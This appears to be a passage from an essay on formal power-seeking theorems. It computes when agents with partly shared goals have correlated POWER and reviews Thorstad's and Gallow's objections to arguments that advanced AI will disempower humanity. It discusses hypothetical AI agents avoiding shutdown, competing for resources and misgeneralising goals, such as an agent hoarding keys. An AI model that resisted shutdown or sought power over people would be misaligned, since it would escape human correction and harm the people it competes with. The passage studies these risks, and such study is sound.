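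The POWER correlation also gives every joint position the same weight, including positions the agents would quickly leave. Like any correlation over outcomes, it may hide serious but rare conflicts. For example, two friends building a house together in Minecraft may help each other in most situations but still both want the same block of gold.

### What the threshold of 0.2 depends on

At β = 0.2, one pair of agents in five has identical goals and the other four pairs have independent ones. The experiments didn't include pairs whose goals were deliberately made slightly similar. A joint goal distribution in which every pair shares some preferences could have the same reward correlation but a different threshold, so the threshold of 0.2 shouldn't be read as the amount of alignment that people need with an AI system to avoid competing with it.

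POWER is an average over pairs of goals, so under this scheme it is a simple mixture at each joint position:

POWER at β = β × (POWER with identical goals) + (1 − β) × (POWER with independent goals).

The covariance between the agents' POWERs across joint positions is then

β²V + β(1 − β)C₁ + (1 − β)²C₀.

V is the variance of POWER when the goals are identical, and C₀ is the covariance, here negative, when the goals are independent. C₁ is the sum of the covariances between POWER with identical goals and each agent's POWER with independent goals. The threshold is the value of β at which the expression equals 0. This value depends on how much POWER varies between positions in each case, so a different grid could have a different threshold even with the same scheme.

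In the one-move game, a second cell for A raises H's average reward by 0.117 if their goals are identical and lowers it by 0.05 if their goals are independent. The two effects cancel when 0.117β = 0.05(1 − β), so the threshold is β ≈ 0.3.

The mutual information between the agents' rewards under this mixing scheme is infinite for any β above 0. Independent continuous rewards have probability 0 of matching exactly, but these rewards match with probability β, and an exact match gives infinitely many digits of one reward from the other. If an observer records the rewards at one joint position to 10 binary digits, the mutual information at β = 0.2 is about 1.3 bits, and with 20 digits it is about 3.3 bits. Two normally distributed rewards with a correlation of 0.2 share only 0.03 bits. At β = 0.1, the agents' goals would have infinite mutual information, but their POWERs would still be negatively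 correlated in the 3 by 3 grid.

### Objections to power-seeking arguments

Some writers use instrumental convergence to argue that advanced AI systems will probably try to disempower humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that such arguments often run together:

- Some things would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
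- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Even fewer people would want to rule the world. An argument that AI systems would disempower humanity therefore has to show that they would care very little about the consequences for people.

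This is a good objection to predicting catastrophe from instrumental convergence alone, but it has less force against the claim that agents with independent goals may compete. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because his goals include other people's welfare, whereas an agent whose goals are independent of H's has no systematic concern for H. His example mainly gives reason to doubt that real AI systems will have independent goals. And two projects that share a computer compete for its time even if neither project involves seeking power over the other.

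The most direct of Thorstad's three further objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, not disempowering anyone. An agent could keep its options open to save whales or help people. Turner and colleagues offer their claim about harm to others only as a conjecture, so on this point they and Thorstad largely agree about what the theorems prove.

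In his next objection, Thorstad imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 places to stay and the rest of the world has three, the best place is in Dreamland under 97% of the reassignments of rewards. By the reasoning behind the theorems, most agents would go there voluntarily, and designers would have an easy way to make AI systems safe. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting sheep in one place and another, then counting states can't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

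The theorems are still correct, since they cover only the case where rewards can fall on any state. Dreamland shows that this is a poor model of most goals. The number of options depends on how finely the modeller divides the world, just as the correlation between H and A changed when an analyst split some outcomes into two versions. A better argument would count only differences that an agent with a realistic goal might care about, such as having more money, which matters for many goals, and would leave out extra places to count sheep.

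Thorstad's last objection is that reassigning an agent's rewards reveals little about how that agent, or one like it, will behave. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most reassignments of his values would make him prefer some crime, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a criminal. Similarly, a reasonably good training process may make harmful goals unlikely, however many of them exist. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their results are most useful as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals.

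The disagreement then depends on how well training works. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. It had come to treat keys as an end rather than a means, and an agent like this would compete for keys even when it had no use for them. Thorstad thinks systems trained on most areas of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows the model understood the moral problem, but it is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do, since models' answers about their values have often been a poor guide to their decisions.

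The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But he argues that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also prefer to keep its options open without preferring to make them as secure as possible. He concludes that showing that AI agents will seek power in a harmful way requires substantial assumptions about what they want. The fish and timber example supports this, because A would lose by disempowering H if it needed H to catch the fish, but might not if it had its own boats.

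*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may not predict much. We can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This is consistent with the conditions for trade, since an agent that can take whatever it needs has less reason to bargain. A weaker agent may need H's fish, labour or permission, and whether it treats H as a rival or a partner depends on its particular goal and on what H has to offer.
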